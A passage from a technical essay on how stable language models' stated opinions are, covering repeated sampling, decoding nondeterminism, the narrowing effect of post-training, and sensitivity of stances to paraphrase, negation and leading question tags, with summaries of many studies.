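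None of those datasets concerned opinions, but the method suggests a way to bound the probability of a stance when answers are short. Suppose the ten texts have a total probability of 90 percent, and those in favour of compulsory voting have a total probability of 60 percent. The probability that an answer favours compulsory voting is then between 60 and 70 percent, because the remaining 10 percent could all fall on either side. For answers of several sentences, ten texts account for almost none of the probability, so the bound is useless and sampling is the only practical option.

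### What repeated sampling has found

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same questions five times each at temperature 0.2. Both models were highly consistent on mathematical problems, but on a subjective task, over half of the tested queries received inconsistent answers. The researchers scored each question by the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and also by entropy. If the five answers split three, one and one, the share is 0.6, the same as for a split of three and two, but the entropy is higher (0.95 compared with 0.67).

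That much inconsistency at such a low temperature suggests that the top answers had similar probabilities. If a model had only two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent at temperature 1, five runs at temperature 0.2 would produce both answers only 7 percent of the time. With probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, they would produce both 46 percent of the time.

The subjective task, however, was emoji prediction, in which a model guesses which emoji belongs to a tweet. Each tweet has a correct label and many plausible wrong ones, so a model can switch between two similar emoji even if its opinions are stable. Zhang and colleagues also found that models often repeated the same wrong emoji, which they take as a sign of a stable inner value. A repeated wrong guess shows that the model's probabilities favour that emoji, but it doesn't show that the model has a stable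 value.

Most models answer political questions more consistently. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models politically worded questions on topics such as immigration and gun control, running each prompt five times at the default temperature. They counted a contradiction when the five answers to one prompt fell on both sides of neutral. In multiple-choice format, four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Falcon 3 10B, never contradicted themselves, while Qwen 3.6 27B contradicted itself on up to 17 percent of prompts. Falcon's rate rose to 7.4 percent when it gave free-text answers to questions with a built-in political premise. Some of that increase may come from the scoring, because the three language models that scored the texts did not always agree on which side a text took.

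These rates are low. Even if every answer took a side and every prompt had a stance probability of 0.95, five runs would contradict each other on 23 percent of prompts. But the rates don't show how the instability is distributed across prompts. Qwen's 17 percent could mean that every prompt had a stance probability of about 0.96, or that Qwen was equally likely to take either side on 18 percent of prompts and always took the same side on each of the others.

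Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked models 42 worldview questions and found that two runs of the same model gave different answers 13 percent of the time on average, while runs of two different models did so 22 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, with answers that differed between runs 5 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was the least, at 21 percent. The researchers reshuffled the options on every call, so these figures include any effect of option order as well as of random sampling.

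Individual answers can also change while the average barely moves. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports tests in which the same models received identical prompts again days or weeks later. A Claude Haiku model gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8 percent of the time after two. A model called Luna, running at temperature 1, matched its earlier answer only 85.6 percent of the time, but its average stance over all items moved by just 0.001.

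All of these results hold the question's wording roughly fixed, but wording often affects the answer more than random sampling does. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), repeated answers written in free sentences disagreed on 2.5 percent of plain questions, while changing the term named in the question altered 8 percent of judgments given in that form.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

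Greedy decoding should return the same text every time, but sometimes it doesn't, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations for every token.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of rounding differences with an unfinished recipe, "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny difference can make "butter" more likely. Every later token then follows from a different text, so the two answers can become very different.

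The order of the additions often changes because of other people's requests. A server processes several prompts together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the arithmetic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that even if a program gives identical results for identical batches, users will still see variation because they can't control which batch their prompt joins. It attributes this diagnosis to Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Joshi and colleagues note that specially written software can remove the effect but runs more slowly.

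*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one fixed prompt on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. When the prompt was run in a batch of eight identical copies, the greedy output differed from that of the prompt run alone, starting at the 58th token. Batches of 32 and 128 did not change the output. The experiment shows that batch size can change greedy output, but not how often it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy outputs also varied across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The variation almost disappeared when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

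Rounding differences can change a greedy choice only where the top two tokens are almost equally likely, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. If a model's greedy answer on compulsory voting changes from one day to the next, with the same weights and prompt, then two tokens were nearly tied at or before the point where it stated its stance. These could have been "Yes" and "No", or two neutral openings that tend to lead to different conclusions.

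A hundred identical greedy answers provide almost no evidence about whether a stance's probability is 0.55 or 0.99, because rounding errors are too small to reverse even a 55 to 45 lead in the opening word. They therefore can't replace a hundred sampled answers.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

A match between decoders would be worth reporting if it predicted something that the stance probability did not. A researcher with an open-weight model could test this on, say, 200 two-sided questions that call for short answers:

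1. Sample 100 answers to each question at temperature 1, sort them by stance and estimate the stance probability. The standard error is 5 percentage points for an even split and about 2 points at 0.95.
2. Answer each question with greedy decoding and with beam widths of 2, 4, 8 and 16, using 32-bit numbers and one prompt at a time to avoid the rounding problem. Fix the length normalisation in advance.
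3. Reword each question in ten ways that keep its meaning, and sample 20 answers to each version.
4. Record how often the majority stance in the reworded versions matches the majority stance in the original.

This comes to 60,000 sampled answers, a modest number for a small model. Aina and Linzen similarly compared samples with beam search for ambiguous grammar, but without the rewording that matters here.

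The simplest analysis compares questions with similar stance probabilities. Among those between 0.6 and 0.7, for example, some will have produced a match between decoders and others a mismatch. If the stance survives rewording 75 percent of the time in both groups, the match is uninformative. To use all the questions at once, the researcher could fit a logistic regression:

log-odds(same stance after rewording) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂D

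L is the distance of the stance probability from an even split, measured in log-odds, and D is 1 if the decoders agreed and 0 if they did not. The coefficient β₂ measures what decoder agreement adds after accounting for L. It is likely to be near zero, because at a fixed stance probability, agreement depends mostly on how predictable the wording is on each side. There is no obvious reason why predictable wording should make a model keep the same stance when it answers a new question.

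The sample of questions needs to include plenty of near-ties, since the decoders will rarely disagree on other questions. Near-ties are also where 100 samples give the least certain estimate, which could produce a false positive. If the true stance probability is 0.68 but the samples give an estimate of 0.62, decoder agreement may provide some of the information the estimate misses, which would push β₂ above zero. To check for this, a researcher can draw a few hundred more samples for the near-ties and see whether β₂ shrinks. If it stays clearly positive, agreement between greedy and beam decoding is evidence of a stable disposition.

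## Why chat models give the same answer under most decoding settings

Post-training usually leaves a chat model with far fewer likely continuations than its base model had. This largely explains why greedy decoding, beam search and sampling tend to produce similar answers. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a firm stance than it may seem, because a model's wording can be highly predictable even when it is about equally likely to take either side.

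### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this narrowing with the *branching factor*, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's complete answers to one prompt, and N is their length in tokens. Dividing H by N gives the average entropy per token, and taking the exponential gives B, which expresses that average as a number of options. If the model chose among k equally likely tokens at every step, B would be exactly k.

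Measured by B, a model that answers "Yes" or "No" with equal probability can be more concentrated than one that always answers "Yes". For example, two models might each give a four-token answer on compulsory voting. The first opens with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and the other three tokens are then certain, so H is ln 2, or 0.69, and B is exp(0.69 / 4), or 1.19. The second always opens with "Yes" but has two equally likely synonyms for each of the other three tokens, so H is 3 ln 2 and B is 1.68.

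Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled answers per prompt, at temperature 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9. They compared base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories. Post-training made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller overall, and in some cases reduced it from about 12 to 1.2 at the first positions. Post-training affected the branching factor far more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

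A branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 250,000 equally likely openings over five tokens, while a factor of 1.2 corresponds to about 2.5. If only two tokens were possible at a step, a factor of 1.2 would mean probabilities of about 95.5 and 4.5 percent. Greedy decoding would always choose the more likely token, sampling at temperature 1 would choose it about 95.5 percent of the time, and sampling at temperature 0.5 would choose it 99.8 percent of the time.

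Beam search is also less likely to return a different stance, at least in short answers. If each of the five tokens after "Yes" has a probability of 0.955, the most probable Yes text accounts for 79 percent of the stance probability of Yes. A search that finds the most probable text must then return Yes whenever that stance probability exceeds 0.56. This guarantee is still of little use in long answers. Yang and colleagues expect beam search to bring little benefit in post-trained models because it has few alternatives to explore, but they did not include it in their decoding test.

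### How the opening narrows the rest

The branching factor usually falls further as an answer gets longer. Yang and colleagues saw this in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, which had no meaning to make the continuation predictable.

To find out why the branching factor declines, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. They conclude that the decline comes from the model conditioning on its own output, while post-training lowers the starting level and makes the early drop steeper. Surprising text that made sense also raised the branching factor. When a model was working through a plan, a message that something had gone wrong raised it more than a message that all was well, though the difference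 was small in the most heavily post-trained models.

None of these tasks involved giving an opinion, but the same process should apply to opinions, leaving a different decoding method few chances to reverse a stance after the opening words. Two methods that share an opening will therefore usually reach the same conclusion. They usually do share an opening, because post-training narrows the model's choices most at the start of the answer.

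Yang and colleagues also tested commitment more directly, by cutting off a model's answers to exam questions at the 25th or 200th token and sampling new endings. Accuracy fell substantially, which they took as a sign that the model was already committed to one line of reasoning. The drop is hard to interpret because, if the settings are unchanged, a new ending sampled after the model's own opening has the same distribution as the original ending, so accuracy should stay the same on average.

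### The test on exam questions

If few continuations are plausible, changing the sampling settings should make little difference. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and averaged the results over 64 trials. The prompts included five worked examples, and the models reasoned in writing before they answered. The table gives accuracy at the default settings and at the loosest ones.

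| Model | Temperature 0.6, nucleus 0.9 | Temperature 1, no nucleus cut-off | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 59.7 | 9.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 50.5 | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% |

In both pairs, the post-trained model lost less than its base model. Yang and colleagues describe the variation in post-trained models as "typically" below 10 percent, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of only three post-trained models in the test, lost 19.8 percent. It also lost slightly more than the 70B base model, so in this comparison greater size added about as much robustness as post-training.

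Decoding settings can also hide the difference between a base model and a chat model. At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, the 70B base and chat models had branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28 on these questions. An experimenter who samples opinions from a base model at such settings may find it almost as consistent as the chat model.

The test is only indirect evidence about opinions. It varied the temperature and the nucleus threshold, not the number of beams, and its questions had right answers. Accuracy is also a total score, so it can stay the same while individual answers change. A model that is insensitive to temperature can still be sensitive to the number of beams, as Falcon was in the political test by Kamal and colleagues.

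### What each stage of post-training does

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Preference training* follows, and makes the model more likely to produce the answers that raters preferred in comparisons. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on the comparisons directly. Another method first trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO to train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

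Yang and colleagues used a story-writing task to measure the branching factor after each stage in OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers released the intermediate versions, and in a public pipeline by RLHFlow and OpenRLHF. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the later Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to measure how much 16 sampled answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

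| Model | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% |
| RLHFlow pipeline | Branching factor | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Variety of meaning, % of base | −62 | −4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Variety of meaning, % of base | −38 | −23 |

Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect in four of the five cases. In the RLHFlow pipeline, PPO narrowed the output about as much as DPO did. Yang and colleagues give a final value of 2.17 for both. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports the same measurements but gives 2.19 for PPO. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's newest answers preserved more variety.

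The training data seem to matter as much as the method. The Think version of Olmo 3 learned from the written reasoning of just two other models and lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct version started from the Think version, trained on examples from a wider range of sources, and recovered some of the variety. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, without example answers or preferences, kept 93 percent of their variety. Suppressing the Think version's written reasoning did not restore the lost variety, so the narrowing was in the weights. Narrowing is not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the texts they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

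Preference training could turn a small majority among raters into a near-unanimous stance. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard result for a method that maximises reward but penalises departures from the base model. The ideal outcome is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the reward for a Yes answer is Δ higher than for a No answer, training multiplies the odds of Yes by exp(βΔ).

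Reward models usually treat Δ as the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If 55 percent of raters prefer the Yes answer, Δ is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts the usual strength of the penalty, which is 1/β in this notation, between 0.01 and 0.1, so β lies between 10 and 100. With β at 10, a model that started evenly split would answer Yes 88 percent of the time. With β at 100, it would answer No about once in 500 million times. Actual training does not fully reach this ideal, but the formula shows how a model could take the same side under every decoding method even if its raters only slightly preferred that side.

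### A few words can narrow a base model

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already produce. To test this, they had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers, and the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer. The base model's branching factor dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions.

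In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) narrowed the range of base models' answers without using a post-trained model. They asked three base models to complete a metaphor about time, 100 times each. Llama 3.1 8B produced many different images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87 percent of its completions compared time to a river. With the same opening, Olmo 3 called time a thief in 85 percent of completions and Qwen3 did so in 76 percent. The effect was weaker for other subjects; the most common image for nostalgia, for example, appeared in only 16 to 31 percent of completions.

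The words "Sure! Happy to help." make the text look like an AI assistant's reply, though they contain no information about time. The base models had evidently learned what such replies tend to contain. A chat model's predictable opinion may likewise be the one its training text makes likely for an assistant character.

### When different models give the same answer

Chat models from different companies often give similar answers too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, at temperature 1 with a nucleus of 0.9. They compared the answers' embeddings to score how similar they were, with 1 as the maximum.

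For the 25 models studied in most detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Across all the models, the figure was about 70 percent. Even at temperature 2, with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 percent of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the 1,250 results formed two main clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

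Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 requests, then collected 20 answers to every version from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to its paraphrases. Changing the wording therefore made little difference to what the models wrote.

These scores can't show that the models kept the same stance. Two essays on compulsory voting with opposite conclusions share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they might also score highly. Jiang and colleagues warn that embeddings may miss some kinds of variation. Opinion questions were also rare in the collection they drew the requests from, with value-laden questions making up 2.3 percent and controversial ones 2.5 percent.

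Still, shared answers suggest that many stated opinions do not originate with the individual model. If five companies' chatbots all support compulsory voting, they may have learned from the same web pages, from text that other chatbots wrote, or from raters with similar instructions. Jiang and colleagues could not separate these causes. Whatever the cause, the chatbots' agreement is much weaker evidence for the view than the agreement of five people who reached it independently. The resemblance between models is also limited, since two different models disagreed more often on the worldview questions of Lopez-Sola and colleagues than two runs of the same model did.

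Fortier and colleagues trace the shared answers to pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five subjects. When the example used the image the model already favoured, that image's share rose to between 48 and 92 percent. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison, and a river remained its most common image for time. The model began to use an implausible metaphor only when the training examples included five to seven copies of it.

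Dierking and colleagues show that more sustained training can change the answer. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one of two opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with one option for each value. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favoured value on nearly all new questions. The shift occurred even when a model had initially leaned the other way. It also carried over to questions about work and family, which were not in the training data, and to answers the models wrote in their own words.

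The two results are compatible. A single odd example has little effect on a model, but hundreds of examples on the same side have a large effect. The reward formula also multiplies the base model's probabilities, so training can easily promote a stance that the base model takes 10 percent of the time, but can hardly promote an answer whose probability is close to zero. Most base models can argue either side of compulsory voting. So pretraining probably supplies the range of opinions a chat model can state, and post-training can determine which it states by default.

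### Fixed hedges and stock phrases

Training can concentrate a chat model's probability on a hedge as easily as on an opinion. If the training examples and raters favour "There are strong arguments on both sides", the model may give that reply under greedy decoding, beam search and nearly every sample. Its branching factor would be close to 1 and its output stable, but its stance would be neutral, so the result would not show which side the model takes when it does take one.

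An answer can also open with a stock phrase before the model has settled on a stance. For example, a 20-token answer might always start with "Compulsory voting is a complex issue" and later support or oppose the policy with equal probability, with every other token certain. Its branching factor would be 2^(1/20), or about 1.04, which is lower than the 1.2 that Yang and colleagues measured, although the stance is an even split. Stock phrases may partly explain the low values at the start of real answers, since many chat replies begin with a pleasantry or restate the question.

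Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording and variety of meaning can move in opposite directions. In story writing, the Think version of Olmo 3 used far more varied words than its base model, but its stories were much more alike in meaning. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions of value, its variety of meaning, measured by embeddings, fell by 78 percent. Yet its answers still contradicted each other on balance, according to a classifier that checks whether one text contradicts another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected different stances or incoherence. The Instruct version's answers no longer contradicted each other on balance, which suggests that its stances had narrowed along with its prose.

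A model may always take the same side for reasons that have little to do with conviction. As Dierking and colleagues continued their one-sided training, the models increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt told them to follow the opposite principle. In most of these cases, the models also failed when asked which option matched that principle. A short round of training on this recognition task restored much of their ability to follow the instruction and mostly preserved their default answers. The models had therefore seemed firm partly because they failed to identify the alternative.

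For opinions, the relevant spread is across stances, and semantic entropy can measure it if hedges form their own group. A chat model that answers Yes in 19 of 20 samples has the same entropy as one that hedges in 19 of 20, so researchers also need to report the most common answer.

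## Whether stated opinions survive rewording and changes of answer format

*Paraphrase robustness* is the degree to which a model's stance stays the same when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Rewording a question tests stability more strictly than changing the decoding method does, because each wording has its own answer distribution. These distributions will be similar if the model treats the wordings as equivalent, but it may not.

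Suppose a model answers "Yes" to "Should voting be compulsory?" with probability 0.98, and to "Should the law require every citizen to vote?" with probability 0.03. Greedy and beam decoding both return Yes to the first question and No to the second. Two sampled answers agree about 95 percent of the time if the wording is the same, and about 5 percent of the time if it differs. Anyone who tested only one wording would report a firm opinion, however many samples and decoders they used, but which opinion they reported would depend on the wording they chose.

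Post-training could turn a small difference in raters' preferences into such a reversal. For example, a base model might be evenly split on both wordings, while 55 percent of raters prefer the Yes answer under the first wording and 45 percent under the second. Under the idealised reward formula with β at 20, the trained model would answer Yes 98 percent of the time to the first wording and 2 percent of the time to the second.

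### Minimal paraphrases in 2024

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier articles that had given language models the Political Compass Test, the 62-statement questionnaire that Kamal and colleagues also used. Only three had checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. Röttger's team wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each statement, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on", and kept everything else constant. They tested these versions at temperature zero on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that most readily gave usable answers.

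Mistral's economic and social scores were −3.6 and −5.2 when it was asked for its "perspective" on the statement, and −6.0 and −3.5 when it was asked how it "perceives" the statement. GPT-3.5's scores moved from −1.5 and −1.9 to −3.2 and −4.4 between two other versions of the prompt. Both shifts are about 3 points on a map whose axes run from −10 to 10, and both are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the test's website placed them in 2020. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map under all ten versions.

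The answers to individual statements were less stable than that suggests. Mistral both agreed and disagreed with 14 of the 62 statements, depending on the version of the prompt, and GPT-3.5 did so with 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Temperature zero shows only the most probable answer, so these contradictions could be complete reversals or small shifts in probability, such as from 0.52 to 0.48.

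Sampling repeated answers to the same prompt can show whether a model had a clear stance before the question was reworded. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to every prompt. Their 239 policy statements came from voting advice applications, questionnaires that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. They counted a model's stance on a statement as reliable only if the 95 percent confidence interval for its share of positive answers excluded both 0.45 and 0.55. Llama 2 70B met this standard for more than 80 percent of the statements. Mistral 7B met it for only about 40 percent, so it had no clear stance on most of them even in their original wording.

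The team also had ChatGPT write three paraphrases of each statement. On a sample of 50 statements, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, to measure the agreement between answers to the original and to a paraphrase. Llama 2 70B scored 0.89, and six students who answered the same statements scored 0.90. Five smaller models scored between 0.52 and 0.66.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* tested models on over 8,000 questions, written by GPT-4, on more than 300 topics. For comparison, 81 people each answered several questions in all their paraphrased versions. The large models (at least 34 billion parameters) were at least as consistent as the people. Chat models were less consistent on topics that GPT-4 had labelled controversial, in every language and country tested.

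### Why these results differ

Model size explains part of the difference. One of the two models in Röttger's paraphrase test had only 7 billion parameters, and Ceron and colleagues found that reliability generally increased with size. The questions also matter, because a political questionnaire consists mostly of contested statements, while many of the 300 topics were uncontroversial.

The studies also measure consistency differently. Röttger and colleagues counted a statement as contradictory if even one of ten versions produced the opposite answer, and Mistral's rate was 23 percent. If each version had an independent 3 percent chance of departing from the model's usual answer, at least one of the ten would do so for 26 percent of statements. A model can therefore give its usual answer 97 percent of the time and still contradict itself on about a quarter of the statements. The contradictions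 in Röttger's data were not independent, however, because they clustered on certain statements.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* compared answer probabilities using a score based on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If the probability of Yes falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the divergence is 0.007, and if it falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the divergence is 0.71. Greedy decoding would switch from Yes to No in both cases. A model that is undecided under every wording scores as highly consistent on this measure.

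This may explain an apparent conflict over base models. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* found that base models were more consistent across paraphrases than their chat versions, except in the case of Llama 3, whereas Ceron and colleagues found that base models produced no reliable answers. Both findings would hold for a base model that always split its probability about evenly between agreeing and disagreeing.

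A fair test compares a model with people, not with perfect consistency, because people also change some answers when the wording stays the same. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that people who answered the same survey items twice, ten days apart, switched sides in 8.1 percent of cases. Respondents simulated with a Qwen model using several standard methods switched sides in 15 to 18 percent.

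### Negation and the pull towards "yes" or "no"

A model that agrees with "Voting should be compulsory" ought to disagree with "Voting should not be compulsory". Ceron and colleagues tested this with a negated version of each statement and an *opposite*, which reverses the meaning without adding "not".

On these tests, a consistent respondent has a negative kappa. If a model agrees with half of the statements and always gives the opposite answer to the negated version, observed agreement is 0 and agreement expected by chance is 0.5. Kappa is then (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or −1. A model that ignored the word "not" would score 1, and one whose answers to the two versions were unrelated would score 0.

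| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Negated statements also confuse people, since the students' kappa was well short of −1, but the models did much worse. If "agree" and "disagree" are equally common, a respondent with a kappa of −0.69 gives the same answer to a statement and its negation 16 percent of the time. Llama 2 70B, with a kappa of −0.36, would do so 32 percent of the time.

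Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but contradicted itself about twice as often on negations. A paraphrase leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model can pass a paraphrase test by responding to the topic or by favouring the word "agree", but neither helps when the meaning is reversed.

Post-training does not necessarily stop rewording from changing a model's answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked language models to interpret the ordinary meaning of legal terms, using nine versions of each question. When a negation was added to a question that asked for agreement, the share of cases judged to be covered by the term shifted by 44 percentage points in the base version of Llama 70B and 46 in the instruction-tuned version. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source and commercial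 models on yes/no questions, replacing words with synonyms or antonyms and adding phrases that invite agreement. The models' answers were especially inconsistent when antonyms were substituted, and many models answered "Yes" more often when the question invited agreement. The paper concludes that some effects of wording are already present in pretrained models and that post-training doesn't fully remove them.

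Survey researchers call people's tendency to agree with whatever they are asked *acquiescence bias*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a neutral choice between two options with several yes/no versions, including "do you agree" and "don't you agree". The models leaned towards "no", whether that word meant agreement or disagreement, so they do not simply copy the human bias. This is compatible with Takayama's result, because a plain "do you agree" puts less pressure on the respondent than a phrase worded to elicit a yes.

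Models also lean in different directions. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) had 14 models evaluate material using positively and negatively phrased prompts, and found that tendencies differed between model families. No single correction will work for all of them, so researchers have to ask each question with both positive and negative phrasing and see whether the answer reverses.

Recent models are still sensitive to such phrases. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test with 20 choices between two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Adding "right?" to a suggestion changed how often a model endorsed it, with effects ranging from −32 to +32 percentage points across 45 models. Newer models were more resistant to this kind of pressure.

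Models that resist "right?" can still be sensitive to wording. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) extended the test to 106 models and found that 103 agreed more often with a suggestion that ended in "maybe?" than with one that ended in "right?". The average gap was 27.3 points. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often after "right?" and 14 points more often after "maybe?".

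Part of this gap is legitimate, because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" makes a weaker claim than the same sentence ending in "right?". Asking only whether to go with Luna removes most of that difference, but the gap was still 20.6 points. The choice of a cat's name is close to a tie for most people, so these figures probably overstate how much a tag would change a model's answer on a subject where it leans strongly to one side.

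### Newer models and contested questions

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B. They used 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, set the temperature to zero and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For each question, they calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one. DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude averaged 90 to 91 percent, and the other two scored lower.

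A score of 90 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that answered "Yes" or "No" at random, with equal probability, to each of the five paraphrases would average 69 percent. The random average is this high because the most common answer always accounts for at least three of the five.

Alhetelah and Ahmad calculated kappa between answers to the original questions and answers to their paraphrases, and it separates the models more clearly. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Those two probably gave the same one-word answer to nearly every question. If such a model's answers matched 88 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.31 would imply that 83 percent would have matched by chance, which happens when the model gives the same answer to about nine questions in ten.

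In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, many of them international disputes. They asked about each issue directly, reversed the framing, translated the question, or added arguments for the opposing side or for both sides. They used three paraphrases for each method and counted the majority answer as the model's stance. The stance stayed the same across all methods in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or 55 percent.

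The table shows the changes that involved only wording or language. The paraphrase column counts issues on which the three direct questions did not all produce the same stance. The other columns compare the majority stance after each change with the majority stance from the direct questions.

| Model | Paraphrase (of 24) | Reversed framing (of 24) | Translation (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 8 | not tested |
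| Llama 3 8B | 7 | 4 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Grok-3-mini | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| o3-mini | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the least affected by paraphrasing; each gave inconsistent answers on one issue. Consistency also varied by issue. Eight of the nine models gave inconsistent answers to the three paraphrases about the dispute over Kashmir, but none did on equal rights for women.

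These figures don't isolate the effect of wording, because Alali and colleagues sampled only one answer to each paraphrase, at a temperature of 0.9. The models' answers were inconsistent in 42 of the 216 combinations, or 19 percent. If a model had a 0.93 probability of giving the same stance under every wording, its three answers would disagree about as often by chance.

Several samples per wording would settle the matter. Let p be the stance probability under a wording chosen at random, and suppose every answer is for or against. Then

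agreement within a wording − agreement between wordings = 2 Var(p)

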